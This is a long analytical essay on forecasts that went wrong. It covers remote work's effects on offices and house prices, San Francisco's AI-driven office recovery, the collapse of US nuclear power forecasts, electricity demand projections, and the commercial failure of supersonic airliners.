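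Some commentators had expected more people to become fully remote. In their 2023 slides, Ramani, Bloom and Alcedo quoted a press forecast that remote work would eliminate the idea of a metropolitan hub entirely. That forecast assumed that lockdown patterns would continue, just as earlier planners had assumed that city centres would keep growing. Employers' expectations were more accurate. In Urban Land Institute research described in *After the pandemic is before the pandemic*, large city-centre employers assumed that about 60% of workers would spend about 40% of their time at home, or about 24% of all working time. *Cities in a post-COVID world* also anticipated weaker demand for downtown offices and a move of professionals to suburbs and small towns near the largest cities.

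Ramani and colleagues conclude that remote work has dispersed activity away from city centres while leaving the wider metropolitan areas intact. Many central households moved within the same labour market and kept their access to jobs, shops and friends. City governments may still lose property tax revenue when households move to suburbs with their own councils.

### What remote work did to house prices

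Office workers who began working remotely wanted space to work at home. In *Housing Demand and Remote Work*, Mondragon and Wieland (2022) compared American metropolitan areas with different amounts of remote work. House prices rose by 0.92% for each extra percentage point of remote work. Home rents also rose, commercial rents fell, and prices rose more for larger homes. They interpret this as a change in what people wanted from a home rather than speculation.

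Estimating a national effect from a comparison between cities is difficult, because some of the price differences come from people moving. When a household leaves San Francisco for Austin, prices tend to fall in San Francisco and rise in Austin, and the two effects largely cancel out nationally. But a household that wants a spare room to work in adds to national demand wherever it lives. Mondragon and Wieland controlled for migration to isolate this second effect. They applied their estimate to the national rise in remote work and concluded that remote work had raised real house prices by 11.9%, out of a total rise of 18.9% between 2019 and 2023.

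These figures come from a 2025 revision. The original version attributed 15.1 points of a 23.8% rise to remote work. Both versions put remote work's share of the rise at about 63%, so this estimate changed less than the estimate of office losses.

Ladenburger found almost no national effect on house prices, with an initial fall of 0.9% and a rise of 1.3% after 50 years. Local changes were much larger, from a fall of 23% in San Francisco to a rise of 27% in Austin. His findings probably differ from Mondragon and Wieland's because every worker in his model buys the same fixed amount of housing. Remote workers can move to a cheaper city but cannot buy a bigger home, and demand for bigger homes is the main part of Mondragon and Wieland's explanation. His results therefore show where demand moved but not the extra demand that remote work created, which theirs include.

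### The doom loop and the AI boom

The decline in office values led to a more pessimistic forecast for cities. Gupta and colleagues warned of an "urban doom loop", in which falling office values reduce property tax revenue and the city has to cut services or raise other taxes. The centre then becomes less attractive, more people and firms leave, and office values fall further.

Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how strongly office values and tax revenue affect each other. If offices provide 10% of a city's tax revenue and lose 40% of their value, revenue falls by 4%. If each 1% of lost revenue then lowers office values by a further 0.5%, the second fall in values is 2%, the third is 0.1%, and values settle about 42% below where they started. For each fall to be as large as the last, each 1% of lost revenue would have to lower office values by 10%, or by 2.5% in a city that got 40%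 of its revenue from offices. Van Nieuwerburgh still regards the loop as a risk for cities that rely heavily on commercial property tax.

San Francisco seemed the city most likely to be hurt by remote work. Tenants held leases on 95% of its office space at the end of 2019. By the third quarter of 2023, 33.9% of downtown offices were vacant, according to figures from the property broker CBRE in The Real Deal's *Downtown office vacancies hit record highs in SF, San Jose and Oakland* (2023). The article also included a prediction that technology would help drive a recovery sooner than people thought. Vacancy rose for another year, peaking at 36.9% in the third quarter of 2024, according to CBRE's *San Francisco Office Figures Q1 2026* (2026).

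San Francisco's office vacancy rate fell from 34.7% to 29.7% in the year to mid-2026, the largest improvement of any major American city, according to the CBRE data in The Real Deal's *SF leads nation in trimming office vacancy rate as AI drives demand* (2026). CBRE's *San Francisco Office Figures Q2 2026* (2026) gives 29.2% for the same quarter, and Cresa's *Q2 2026 San Francisco Office Occupiers Guide* (2026) gives 26.5%. The two brokers' figures differ by about as much as the rate moves in six months, so comparisons over time should use one broker's figures.

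AI companies took much of the space, accounting for 30% of leasing in San Francisco from 2023 to mid-2026 and 58% in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic had 160 people in 17,000 square feet in 2023. By November 2026 it had taken nearly a million square feet, as Kaufman (2026), a property developer, wrote in *San Francisco's AI Rebound Is Real, and So Is the Concentration Risk*. OpenAI also occupied nearly a million square feet. Together, the two companies' space equals roughly 2% of the city's office space.

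Without the AI boom, San Francisco's office vacancy rate might well have kept rising past its 2024 peak. In December 2025, AI companies filled about 7 million square feet, or 12% of the city's occupied office space, according to The Real Deal's *AI boom fuels San Francisco's latest office leasing achievement* (2025). Another 30 million square feet were vacant at the time, according to *Tenants in San Francisco Seeking Record Office Space* (2025). If the AI companies' offices had also been empty, the vacancy rate would have been about 42% instead of 34%. This difference overstates their contribution, because landlords would have let some of the space to other firms, perhaps at lower rents.

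Forecasts based on recent demand also underestimated the recovery. VTS, a company that sells leasing software and data, predicted that tenants would lease 9 million square feet in San Francisco in 2025, but they leased 11.1 million. Its forecast for 2026 was 12.8 million, according to Commercial Observer's *San Francisco Office Demand Set to Climb 15% in 2026* (2026), though VTS said a cut in AI funding could greatly reduce demand.

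### Cities with fewer AI tenants

Offices have recovered at different speeds in different cities, which makes a general return to the workplace a less likely cause of the recovery. Greater Boston has many technology workers but has attracted fewer AI companies than San Francisco. AI companies leased less than 3.7 million square feet in Greater Boston after 2019, against more than 10 million in San Francisco, according to Banker & Tradesman's *Cambridge Plays Catch-up in AI Office Space Race*. By the third quarter of 2026, 24% of Greater Boston's offices were vacant, and tenants had given up 1.3 million square feet more than they had taken since the start of the year.

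Boston has AI tenants, including Anthropic, which leased space in East Cambridge in the third quarter. It is also a large market for life sciences, which may have had troubles of its own. The difference from San Francisco is large, but comparing two cities cannot establish its cause. VTS data on seven markets show a similar contrast. Banker & Tradesman's *Boston Lagging in AI Office Boom* (2026) reports that technology firms' demand for offices rose by more than 45% in San Francisco and Seattle in 2025, while Boston and Los Angeles were the only two markets where it did not grow.

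New York's offices recovered without depending much on AI. AI companies leased 415,000 square feet there in the first quarter of 2026, according to Commercial Observer's *San Francisco's AI Leasing Leads National Office Demand in Q1* (2026). That is about 4% of average quarterly leasing if the city meets VTS's forecast of 39.8 million square feet for the year. Banks and trading firms took most of the largest new leases in 2025. VTS attributes the growth to financial firms, demand for better buildings and continued pressure to return to the office.

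Demand also moved between buildings within the same city. By early 2026, BXP, the largest listed owner of American offices, had let 98.8% of its space in central Boston and Cambridge but only 82% in the Boston suburbs. The company owns mostly high-quality buildings, so its nearly full towers are a poor guide to the wider region, where 24% of office space was vacant.

In some cities, office vacancy falls because owners convert offices into homes, which removes them from the count. Cresa noted that in San Francisco almost all the improvement came from new leasing. Conversion is a useful way to adapt to lower demand, but it does not bring office tenants back.

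Five districts in San Francisco, San Jose and New York accounted for nearly three-quarters of AI companies' demand for office space in mid-2026, according to *AI Is Rewiring the Office-Leasing Playbook* by Masiello (2026), a co-founder of VTS. He expects this demand to spread, and points to a 390% rise in Seattle in a year. High rents in San Francisco could drive that spread, a form of feedback. But his company sells data to landlords, and large percentage increases are easy from a small base.

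### What came back

In the first months of 2026, demand for new offices in San Francisco was above its 2018–2019 level, according to the VTS figures in Neely (2026), *San Francisco is only US gateway market to eclipse pre-pandemic office demand*. Rents have partly recovered. The average asking rent reached $72.68 per square foot in the third quarter of 2026, the highest since 2023, according to PwC's *Markets to Watch*. But real rents on new leases in the city had fallen by 35% between 2019 and 2023, and asking rents may not reflect free months and other discounts.

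Occupancy is much further from its old level than demand is. About 29% of the city's offices were vacant in mid-2026, compared with about 5% at the end of 2019. Demand measures how much space tenants are looking for now, while vacancy also reflects the space that earlier tenants gave up. If vacancy kept falling by five percentage points a year, it would return to 5% in about 2031. That projection assumes that AI companies keep hiring and leasing at their present rate.

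Home working has persisted. Workplaces in ten large American cities were about half as full in July 2024 as before the pandemic, measured by people passing through entrances, and the national rate of home working barely changed in the following two years. San Francisco's recovery therefore came mainly from new companies filling space that others had left. The median price of a single-family home there also rose by 29% in a year, according to Kaufman, although Ladenburger had estimated that the city had the largest loss from remote work. That increase does not show that the households that left after 2020 have returned.

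Previous owners do not recover their losses when a building fills up again. The largest San Francisco office sale in the third quarter of 2026 was 225 Bush Street, which sold for $221 million, or about $377 per square foot (Cushman & Wakefield, 2026). The buyer acquired it through a deed in lieu of foreclosure, in which a borrower gives up a building to settle a debt.

AI companies leased 4.4 million square feet in the first three quarters of 2026, more than twice as much as in all of 2025. Those figures end in September, before technology shares fell in November. Even the next figures may show little change in occupancy, because long leases delay the damage, as they did after 2020. Anthropic's lease at 300 Howard Street runs for 13 years, and the company will move in gradually during 2027. A company that needs less space than it has leased usually tries to sublet the rest, so a rise in sublease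 space would be an earlier warning than a rise in vacancy. In the third quarter of 2026, sublease space in San Francisco was 60% below its 2024 peak.

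## How nuclear power fell short of its forecasts

Electric utilities have to commit even further ahead than office tenants do. American utilities that applied in 1968 for a permit to build a reactor waited more than eight years, on average, for the plant to enter service, so they had to forecast electricity demand for the late 1970s. Until the mid-1970s, utilities mostly forecast demand by projecting past trends. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body, explains that those trends had been steady and steep, and that utilities saw little reason to expect a change.

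### 850 gigawatts by 2000

The Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, made the official forecasts. Its low estimate in 1974 was that the country would have 850 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000, according to Cope and Bauman's *Expansion Potential for Existing Nuclear Power Station Sites* (1977). A large reactor of the time supplied about one gigawatt. President Nixon had predicted in 1973 that nuclear plants would generate half the nation's electricity by 2000, the historian Daniel Pope writes in *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*. In 2000 the country had about 98 gigawatts, which produced about a fifth of its electricity.

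The Commission had some reason for confidence. In 1962 it had projected 5 gigawatts by 1970 and 40 by 1980. Montgomery and Quirk's *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (1978) puts installed capacity at 5.0 gigawatts in 1970 and 39.8 by 1976. In 1974 the old forecast would have looked, if anything, too cautious. But plants that opened in the early 1970s had been ordered in the 1960s, so installed capacity could keep rising for years after utilities had stopped wanting new reactors.

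Officials lowered the forecast quickly after 1974. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over the forecasting and published the next two rounds. The 1979 figure comes from the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, which worked out what the government had expected before the Three Mile Island accident that March.

| Forecast | US nuclear capacity in 2000 (gigawatts) |
|---|---|
| 1974, low estimate | 850 |
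| 1975, low estimate | 625 |
| By 1977, low and high estimates | 380 to 620 |
| 1979, expectations from before the accident | 340 |
| Actual | about 98 |

The 1974 forecast was about 750 gigawatts too high, and officials had already cut 510 gigawatts, roughly two-thirds of that error, before the 1979 accident. A like-for-like comparison would show an even larger cut, because the 1974 figure of 850 gigawatts was a low estimate and the later figure of 340 was not.

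### Demand that doubled every decade

From about 1960 until the early 1970s, American electricity use grew by about 7% a year, a rate that doubles use in just over ten years. Use had doubled in the 1950s and again in the 1960s, and planners treated the growth as inevitable. Pope quotes a utility publication that compared electric power to love because nobody ever gets quite enough of it.

Nuclear forecasters also needed to know how much of the nation's energy would be used to make electricity, and how much of that electricity would come from reactors. Extrapolating trends misled them about electricity's share as well. *What Can History Teach Us* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compares old American energy forecasts with actual use. The last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo, by Dupree and West, assumed that total energy use would keep growing at 3.6% a year and reach 201 exajoules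 in 2000. Actual use was 103 exajoules. In the 1960s, another analyst, Starr, noticed that the share of energy used to make electricity was growing by 2.6% a year, and his trend line reached 50% in 2000. The actual share was 33%. Starr's article did not discuss where this growth might stop, although a share cannot pass 100%.

Dupree and West's total was about 2 times too high, Starr's share about 1.5 times and Nixon's nuclear share about 2.5 times. Because such errors multiply, a forecaster who combined the three would have expected more than 7 times as much nuclear electricity as the country produced. The Commission's estimate of 850 gigawatts was nearly 9 times too high. The Commission did not necessarily calculate in this way, but several moderate errors could have produced one that large.

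The growth rate matters so much because utilities build new plants to meet the increase in demand. Suppose a utility's customers use 10,000 megawatts at the busiest hour, and the utility plans to meet the next ten years of growth with 1,000-megawatt reactors. If demand grows 7% a year, it reaches about 19,700 megawatts, and the utility needs nearly ten new reactors. If growth falls to 3%, demand reaches about 13,400 megawatts, and the utility needs three or four. Demand in the tenth year is about a third lower than expected, but the need for new plants is almost two-thirds lower. If the utility has already ordered ten reactors, it has to cancel or postpone six.

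A 1968 plan for the Pacific Northwest called for 20 large new power plants by 1990, most of them nuclear. A consortium of public utilities began building five reactors and finished one, seven years late and at about eight times the original cost estimate. In 1983 the consortium defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds.

### What the oil shock did to orders

The Arab oil embargo that began in October 1973 raised fuel prices, which might have been expected to help nuclear power because uranium was a small part of a reactor's costs. Coal, the main alternative, became more expensive too. Its spot price rose about 300% in 1974, after a strike and a rush by utilities to replace oil. The shock did help nuclear power in France, which had little coal or oil of its own and a single national utility to carry out a plan. Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten* (1980) reported that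 France had 15 reactors running and 31 under construction. France aimed to get half its electricity from reactors by 1985 and later got more than 70%.

American utilities had to raise money from investors and get their prices approved by state regulators. Higher fuel prices pushed up electricity bills, so customers used less. A recession and mild weather in 1974 reduced demand further. Some utilities were short of money even before the oil embargo. In March 1973, a Georgia utility postponed two reactors because regulators refused it a price increase. During 1974, utilities delayed 36% of all reactors under construction by an average of two years, mostly by choice. An American Nuclear Society article on the history of reactor construction also describes deliberate slowdowns as utilities ran short of money and became unsure that demand would keep growing.

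Montgomery and Quirk, two economists writing in January 1978, counted orders and cancellations for each year:

| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled | Net orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 15 | 1 | 14 |
| 1971 | 21 | 1 | 20 |
| 1972 | 38 | 5 | 33 |
| 1973 | 37 | 5 | 32 |
| 1974 | 33 | 11 | 22 |
| 1975 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| 1976 | 3 | 10 | −7 |

Orders stayed high for about a year after the embargo and then collapsed. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, and more than half of all the reactors they ever ordered, according to Koomey and Hultman (2011) in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*.

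The utilities that kept building soon had far more capacity than they needed. Utilities normally keep a reserve margin (spare capacity as a share of peak demand) of 15% to 20%. Koomey and Hultman calculate that the national margin jumped to 27% in 1974 and 35% in 1975, then stayed between 30% and 41% until at least 1984. Many utilities kept building during those years because they expected fast growth to return.

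The embargo was only one reason growth in electricity use slowed. By the late 1970s nearly every household in California's Sacramento Valley had an air conditioner, so the state's energy commission argued, correctly, that this use of electricity could not grow much more. A trend nearing saturation would have slowed without any shock, and the embargo probably made it slow earlier and more sharply.

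### A forecast that fell every year

Each year the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, published the utilities' combined forecast of electricity demand for the next ten years. On a chart, each new forecast started lower and rose more gently than the one before, so the lines spread out like a fan. Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989), in *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future*, noted that every forecast published since 1974 had been too high, and compared them with forecasts from simple standard models to see whether the utilities should have done better.

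In 1977 utilities expected electricity demand to grow 5.7% a year over the following decade. Their forecast fell to 4.0% in 1980 and 2.5% in 1984, according to the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory's *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand* (1994). Demand actually grew about 3% a year in the 1980s.

The trend in electricity demand had changed slope, but the utilities treated the change more like a pulse, a temporary departure from the trend. National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts*, a study of the forecasts from 1974 to 1983, suggests why. Economic growth slowed unexpectedly, and the utilities either thought high electricity prices were temporary or underestimated how much customers would cut back in response.

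Suppose true growth has dropped from 7% to 3%, but a cautious planner thinks the drop may be temporary and moves the forecast a quarter of the way towards the latest figure each year. The forecasts are then 7.0%, 6.0%, 5.3%, 4.7%, 4.3% and 3.9%. Each revision seems sensible on its own because one bad year is weak evidence, but every forecast is too high.

A long run of revisions in the same direction suggests a flawed forecast, because a forecast that makes full use of what is known should be about as likely to be revised up as down. The utilities lowered their forecasts every year from 1977 to 1987. If each of those ten revisions had been a coin toss, the chance of ten falls would have been about 1 in 1,000. Some of the run was bad luck, since the second oil shock of 1979 and the recession that followed were new information, but luck is unlikely to explain all ten revisions.

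A forecast can also look accurate because two errors cancel. In 1963 the research institute Resources for the Future projected that American energy use would grow at a steady rate until 2000. Use grew faster than projected in the 1960s and more slowly after the embargo, so the forecast for 1980 was almost exactly right. A reviewer in 1980 might well have trusted the method, but the study's medium projection for 2000 was 141 exajoules, and actual use was 103.

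### Why reactors became so expensive

Even with slower growth, utilities might have preferred reactors to coal plants if reactors had been cheap. In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price of $132 per kilowatt, about the same as a coal plant. General Electric and Westinghouse sold 13 plants at fixed prices by mid-1966 and may have lost about $1 billion on them. Utilities then ordered dozens more without a fixed price, but based their cost estimates on the earlier fixed prices.

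Reactors ordered in 1966 were initially estimated to cost an average of $125 per kilowatt, but those completed by early 1977 had cost about $240. For reactors ordered in 1968, the figures were $155 and $460. Reactors took so long to build that a utility choosing one in 1970 or 1971 could not make these comparisons. The prices available then came from the fixed-price plants, on which the manufacturers had taken the losses.

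Inflation explains only some of the increase. The cost of a kilowatt of new nuclear capacity rose by 136% between 1972 and 1976. Montgomery and Quirk estimate that it would have risen by about 60% if nuclear construction costs had followed those of the construction industry and interest costs had followed interest rates. The rest has two main explanations.

One explanation is that the nuclear industry grew faster than its suppliers and regulators could manage, an example of feedback. Utilities made about 50 new commitments in 1966 and 1967, and applications piled up at the Commission. Manufacturers delivered pressure vessels late, and skilled labour was scarce. Another explanation is that opponents of nuclear power used licensing hearings to delay plants and obtain stricter rules. In 1971 a court ruled in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland that the Commission had to consider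 all the environmental effects of a reactor. The trade magazine *Electrical World* estimated that the ruling had delayed some 48 plants by October 1972.

The time that the Commission took to issue construction permits helps to separate the effects of opposition from those of bottlenecks. Contested applications made in 1966 took 13.8 months on average, and those made in 1970 took 40.8 months. Uncontested applications also slowed, from 8.7 months to 28.3, though the second average is rough because only three of the 1970 applications went uncontested. Opposition therefore cannot have been the whole cause of the delays, although the Commission's staff may have worked more slowly even on uncontested cases because they expected objections. Montgomery and Quirk conclude that bottlenecks caused most of the cost increases before 1970, and that opponents' interventions caused most of those afterwards,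 through delay and stricter standards.

Pope reports that most studies have found the cost of regulation largely justified by safety and security. Koomey and Hultman add that the industry made itself vulnerable by starting to build some reactors with as little as 10% of the design finished, so builders had to solve problems or meet new rules after pouring concrete.

Delays and high interest rates compounded each other's effect on the cost of nuclear plants. A hypothetical utility that spreads $500 million of labour and materials over five years and borrows at 6% owes about $564 million when the plant opens. If it takes ten years and borrows at 10%, it owes about $797 million, more than a third of which is interest. As the time needed to license and build actual reactors rose from five years in 1967 to nine in 1976, interest rose from about 17% of total cost to nearly 30%. American interest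 rates peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981.

### Did Three Mile Island end the boom?

On 28 March 1979, technical failures and operator mistakes at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, drained cooling water from a reactor and severely damaged its core. Little radiation escaped, but the accident held the nation's attention for days. In the popular account, it turned the public against nuclear power and led regulators to impose such expensive rules that utilities gave up on the technology.

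The American nuclear industry was already in decline before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. Regulators issued 23 construction permits in 1974 and only two in 1979. Utilities ordered just two reactors in 1978, the year before the accident. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, found that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Time reported that utilities dropped plans for nine reactors in the year after it, which was similar to the 11 cancellations in 1974, 10 in 1976 and 8 in 1977.

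The 40% figure implies that 60% of cancellations came after the accident, but it is unclear how many of those the accident caused. Utilities had other good reasons to cancel reactors in the early 1980s, when reserve margins were above 30% and interest rates were near 20%. Koomey and Hultman also point out that costs and delays grew in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident at the time. They conclude that the other causes together mattered more for new orders, but doubt that anyone will ever know exactly how much the accident contributed.

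The accident probably did the most harm to reactors that were already under construction. Koomey and Hultman compared reactors' construction times by the year work began. The shortest time was about five years for reactors begun between 1966 and 1972, rose sharply for those begun in 1973, peaked for those begun in 1974 and then fell. Reactors begun in 1973 and 1974 were partly built when the new safety rules arrived, so their builders may have had to redo finished work, while the builders of later ones could change the plans. Koomey and Hultman call this evidence suggestive, because high interest rates and surplus capacity affected the same plants in the same years.

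In 1979, the GAO calculated that nuclear capacity would peak at 152 gigawatts if regulators issued no new permits but utilities finished every plant that already had one. Regulators did stop issuing permits, but capacity peaked at only about 100 gigawatts because utilities abandoned plants with roughly 50 gigawatts of capacity after obtaining permission to build them. The accident could have caused some of that substantial loss, but it could not account for most of the shortfall from 850 gigawatts to 100.

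The accident may also have prevented a recovery. Reactor orders had always come in waves, falling from 31 in 1967 to 8 in 1969 and then climbing to 38 in 1972. Early in 1978, Montgomery and Quirk could not tell whether the latest fall was a pause or a permanent shift away from nuclear power. The government still expected 340 gigawatts by 2000, more than three times what the country eventually built. If the country would have reached that level without the accident, the accident did enormous damage. But the government's three previous forecasts had all been too high, and all had relied on orders picking up.

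A recovery would in any case have had to wait until demand used up the surplus capacity, and by then the electricity market had changed for reasons unrelated to the accident. A 1978 law known as PURPA let independent companies sell power to utilities. These companies had to pay for cost overruns themselves, whereas the old utilities could pass much of the cost on to their customers, and they avoided reactors. Generation by firms other than utilities rose from 71 billion kilowatt-hours in 1979 to almost 400 billion in 1995.

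Public opinion changed less than one might expect. A Harris poll about a year after the accident found that most Americans still favoured nuclear power, although a similar majority opposed building a plant in their own community. Koomey and Hultman think the accident did lasting harm to the industry's credibility because the industry had assured people that it could not happen. They say earlier events, including a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant, had the same effect.

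### When an accident did close plants

After Three Mile Island, American utilities kept nearly all their existing reactors running and finished many that were under construction. Nuclear power's share of the country's electricity rose from 11% in 1980 to about 20%. The 1986 reactor explosion at Chernobyl in Ukraine had a more direct effect in Italy, where voters approved three referendums in 1987 that effectively shut down the country's nuclear industry.

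The Fukushima accident, which followed an earthquake and tsunami in March 2011, led Japan and Germany to shut down working reactors. Japan took all of its reactors out of service and has since restarted only some of them. Germany closed eight within months and the last three in April 2023. Neither country had surplus capacity like that of the United States in 1979, and Japan had to import fuel to replace the lost power, so ordinary economics does not explain the closures. Without the accident, most of those reactors would have kept running.

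Germany's case is more complicated than Japan's because the German parliament had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. The government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed the extension after Fukushima. The accident therefore led the government to restore an older policy, which it could do quickly because political opposition to nuclear power was decades old.

The world's nuclear industry had stalled long before 2011. The number of operating reactors rose only from 420 in 1989 to 443 in 2019. Hultman and Koomey argue that the industry worldwide already faced serious economic obstacles before the 2011 accident, as the American industry had before 1979. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body for nuclear energy, lowered its projections of world capacity in 2030 by less than a tenth in 2011 and kept lowering them for several years, much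 as American utilities had done with their demand forecasts. It began raising its projections again in 2021.

After an accident, a government can order existing plants to close within months, causing a sudden drop in the amount of nuclear power. The American forecasts failed mainly because utilities stopped ordering new plants. This slowed growth, and the full effect on the total took two decades to appear.

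### The opposite error

By the late 1980s American utilities were wary of high forecasts, because a company that built an unneeded plant could lose a great deal of money, and regulators might not let it recover the cost from customers. Hudson (1993), in *Analysis of Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, observed that many utilities now had an incentive to keep their forecasts low, because a modest underestimate gave them a reason to postpone large, slow projects. They were forecasting demand growth of about 2% a year, though recent growth had averaged about 3%. Each time demand exceeded the forecast, they raised the next one by little more than the amount of the miss. If demand turned out higher, they planned to add gas-fired plants, which are much faster to build.

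Hudson also doubted that anyone could forecast demand as precisely as the industry claimed, given how far its forecasts had moved. NERC gave an 80% probability that peak demand would grow by between 0.7% and 2.9% a year from 1991 to 2001, but only about a decade earlier the utilities' central forecast had been 4.0%.

Growth in electricity demand then slowed further, to about 1% a year by 2008, and forecasts were again too high. Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues studied long-term forecasts made in the mid-2000s by twelve utilities in the western United States. Most of the utilities overestimated growth in both total consumption and peak demand, largely because they assumed too much economic growth. Consumption fell sharply in the recession of 2009 and then stayed nearly flat for about a decade, so many planners came to regard flat demand as normal.

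Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run online services and AI systems, have overturned that expectation. They need large amounts of power at a single site, and a company can build one faster than a utility can usually build a big power plant and the lines to connect it. In 1993 Hudson warned that the outlook could change materially if a major new use of electricity appeared. His example was widespread use of battery-powered cars, which the forecasts he reviewed left out.

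The old trend in electricity demand was broken by growth in computing, which came from outside the households, factories and shops whose habits the forecasts had tracked. The US Energy Information Administration, in its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), describes its projections as what could happen under specific assumptions, not what will happen. A projection of flat demand depends on no large new group of customers appearing.

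Small differences in growth rates have large consequences for planners in this position. If a utility expects no growth and demand grows 3% a year, its customers will need about 34% more power after ten years than it planned for. If the utility instead overreacts to the first years of growth and plans for 7% a year, it will prepare for almost twice the original demand. If growth then settles at 3%, it will have built nearly three times the new capacity its customers need.

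## How supersonic airliners, farm telephones and diesel cars lost their markets

Supersonic airliners fell short of forecasts in the same years as nuclear power. In *Exercising caution in the face of techno-optimism*, a review of a book by the energy scholar Vaclav Smil, Rao notes that Smil groups the two together as inventions that looked set to dominate. Farm telephones and diesel cars differ because they had won large markets before losing them. People usually blame a single shock for each failure: the 1973 oil crisis for the airliners, the Great Depression for the telephones and the Volkswagen scandal for diesel. The dates fit these explanations less well than one might expect.

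### A trend in speed

The Douglas DC-3, which entered service in 1936, cruised at about 200 miles an hour. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at about 600, an increase of roughly 5% a year. A forecaster who extended that trend would have expected airliners to reach 1,350 miles an hour, about twice the speed of sound, in 1974. The Anglo-French Concorde began carrying passengers at that speed in January 1976.

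The trend was therefore a good guide to when someone would build such an aircraft but a bad guide to how many airlines would buy one. In 1961 the manufacturer Douglas forecast a market for hundreds of supersonic airliners, according to AirVectors, an aviation history site. A British government committee had estimated 150 to 500. When Congress ended the American programme in 1971, 26 airlines still had orders for 122 of the planned aircraft, HistoryNet reports. Two airlines eventually flew 14 Concordes.

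*The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of the 1974 book *Advice and Dissent* by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, reports that American manufacturers, aviation officials and the Air Force generally regarded a supersonic airliner as the "next inevitable advance" in commercial flying. They also feared that Britain and France, or the Soviet Union, would take the market if the United States did not build one. President Kennedy committed the government to an American project in June 1963, days after Pan American World Airways took options on six Concordes. His proposal to Congress used market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, although the institute had concluded that "there is no economic justification for an SST [supersonic transport] program".

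### The boom under the flight path

An aircraft that flies faster than sound trails a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a sudden bang. The bang follows the aircraft along the whole supersonic part of the route, in a strip tens of miles wide, rather than happening only once when the aircraft passes the speed of sound.

Engineers measure a sonic boom as extra air pressure in pounds per square foot. Kennedy's proposal predicted that the public would accept a boom of 1 pound, that 1.5 would provoke scattered reactions, and that 2 would probably provoke a reaction, especially at night. It compared 2.5 to thunder at close range. The aircraft was to stay below 1.5 while cruising.

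Boeing could not build an economical aircraft that small. In its design, the machinery for swinging the wings back at high speed was too heavy. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the programme, then chose a larger aircraft with fixed wings because more seats would spread the cost. The design weight rose from 350,000 pounds to 750,000, and the expected boom rose to 2 pounds in cruise and 3.5 during acceleration. An aircraft big enough for airlines to make money would have produced a boom that people under the route would not have tolerated.

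The FAA had already tested how much noise people would tolerate. For several months in 1964, military aircraft produced eight sonic booms a day over Oklahoma City, averaging 1.3 pounds per square foot. The share of polled residents who thought they could live with the booms fell from 91% near the start to 73% at the end, while the share who were more than a little annoyed rose from 37% to 56%. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback* reports that the FAA treated the final 73% as a vindication. The planned airliner would have been louder than the test flights.

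The FAA nevertheless kept estimating the market as if the aircraft could fly at full speed over land. In 1968 the programme's director still expected people to accept the boom as they had accepted the drawbacks of earlier transport advances. The estimates depended on an unstated assumption that full-speed flights over land would be permitted, and the programme was making that less likely.

The opposition that followed was a case of feedback. In 1967 William Shurcliff, a physicist in Massachusetts, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, which he ran from home in the evenings. He sent newspapers maps of the areas the booms would cover, and the League grew to about 4,000 members. In 1969 two reviews for President Nixon criticised the aircraft's costs and noise, and one recommended ending the contracts. Nixon continued the project but promised that the aircraft would not fly supersonically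 over the United States, which removed domestic routes from a market that was already doubtful.

Congress easily approved money for the project until 1969. In 1970 the House of Representatives approved it by only 176 to 172, and in December the Senate rejected it by 52 to 41. The Senate ended the funding in 1971 with another vote, 51 to 46 according to Gizmodo. Primack and von Hippel conclude that noise first drew national attention to the aircraft, but that Congress stopped paying mainly because it had other priorities and because experts testified that the aircraft would barely cover its costs. One expert calculated that it would burn twice as much fuel per seat-mile as a Boeing 747, though fuel was still cheap at the time.

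### Concorde's customers left before the oil shock

American airlines could still buy Concorde, but they began to withdraw a year before the oil crisis. The Press' *Concorde refused* (1972) reported that United Airlines gave up options on six aircraft in October 1972, saying they did not suit its route planning. Pan American and Trans World Airlines (TWA) withdrew at the end of January 1973. The next day, the British minister responsible told the House of Commons that he hoped both would order later (Hansard, 1973). Within a week, Aviation Week (1973) predicted slower production.

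The FAA adopted its ban on civil supersonic flight over the United States on 27 March 1973, a decision that AFP (1973) described as long expected. Continental Airlines dropped three Concorde options days later. The Press' *No Concorde purchase* (1973) quoted an airline spokesman who denied that the ban was a factor and said Concorde's abilities were of little use on Continental's routes. The effect of the ban is hard to separate from that of the routes, because most of Continental's and United's routes crossed land, where a supersonic airliner would have had to fly slowly, and airlines had known for years that a ban was likely.

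Arab oil producers began their embargo that October. Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs* attributes the loss of Concorde's potential buyers to the rise in oil prices. Concorde was vulnerable because it used three and a half times as much fuel per passenger-mile as a 747. If, for example, fuel for one passenger across the Atlantic cost an airline $20 on a 747 and $70 on Concorde, tripling the price of fuel would raise the extra cost of flying supersonically from $50 to $150.

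Some airlines were still interested when the shock came. *Pan Am's Concorde Retreat*, in Time, listed commitments from China for three aircraft and Iran for two, and options held by Japan Air Lines for three and Qantas for four. Middle East Airlines, which had two options, expected to make a profit between Beirut and New York with 52% of its seats full, according to Heritage Concorde, and extended its deadline from November 1973 to the end of January 1974.

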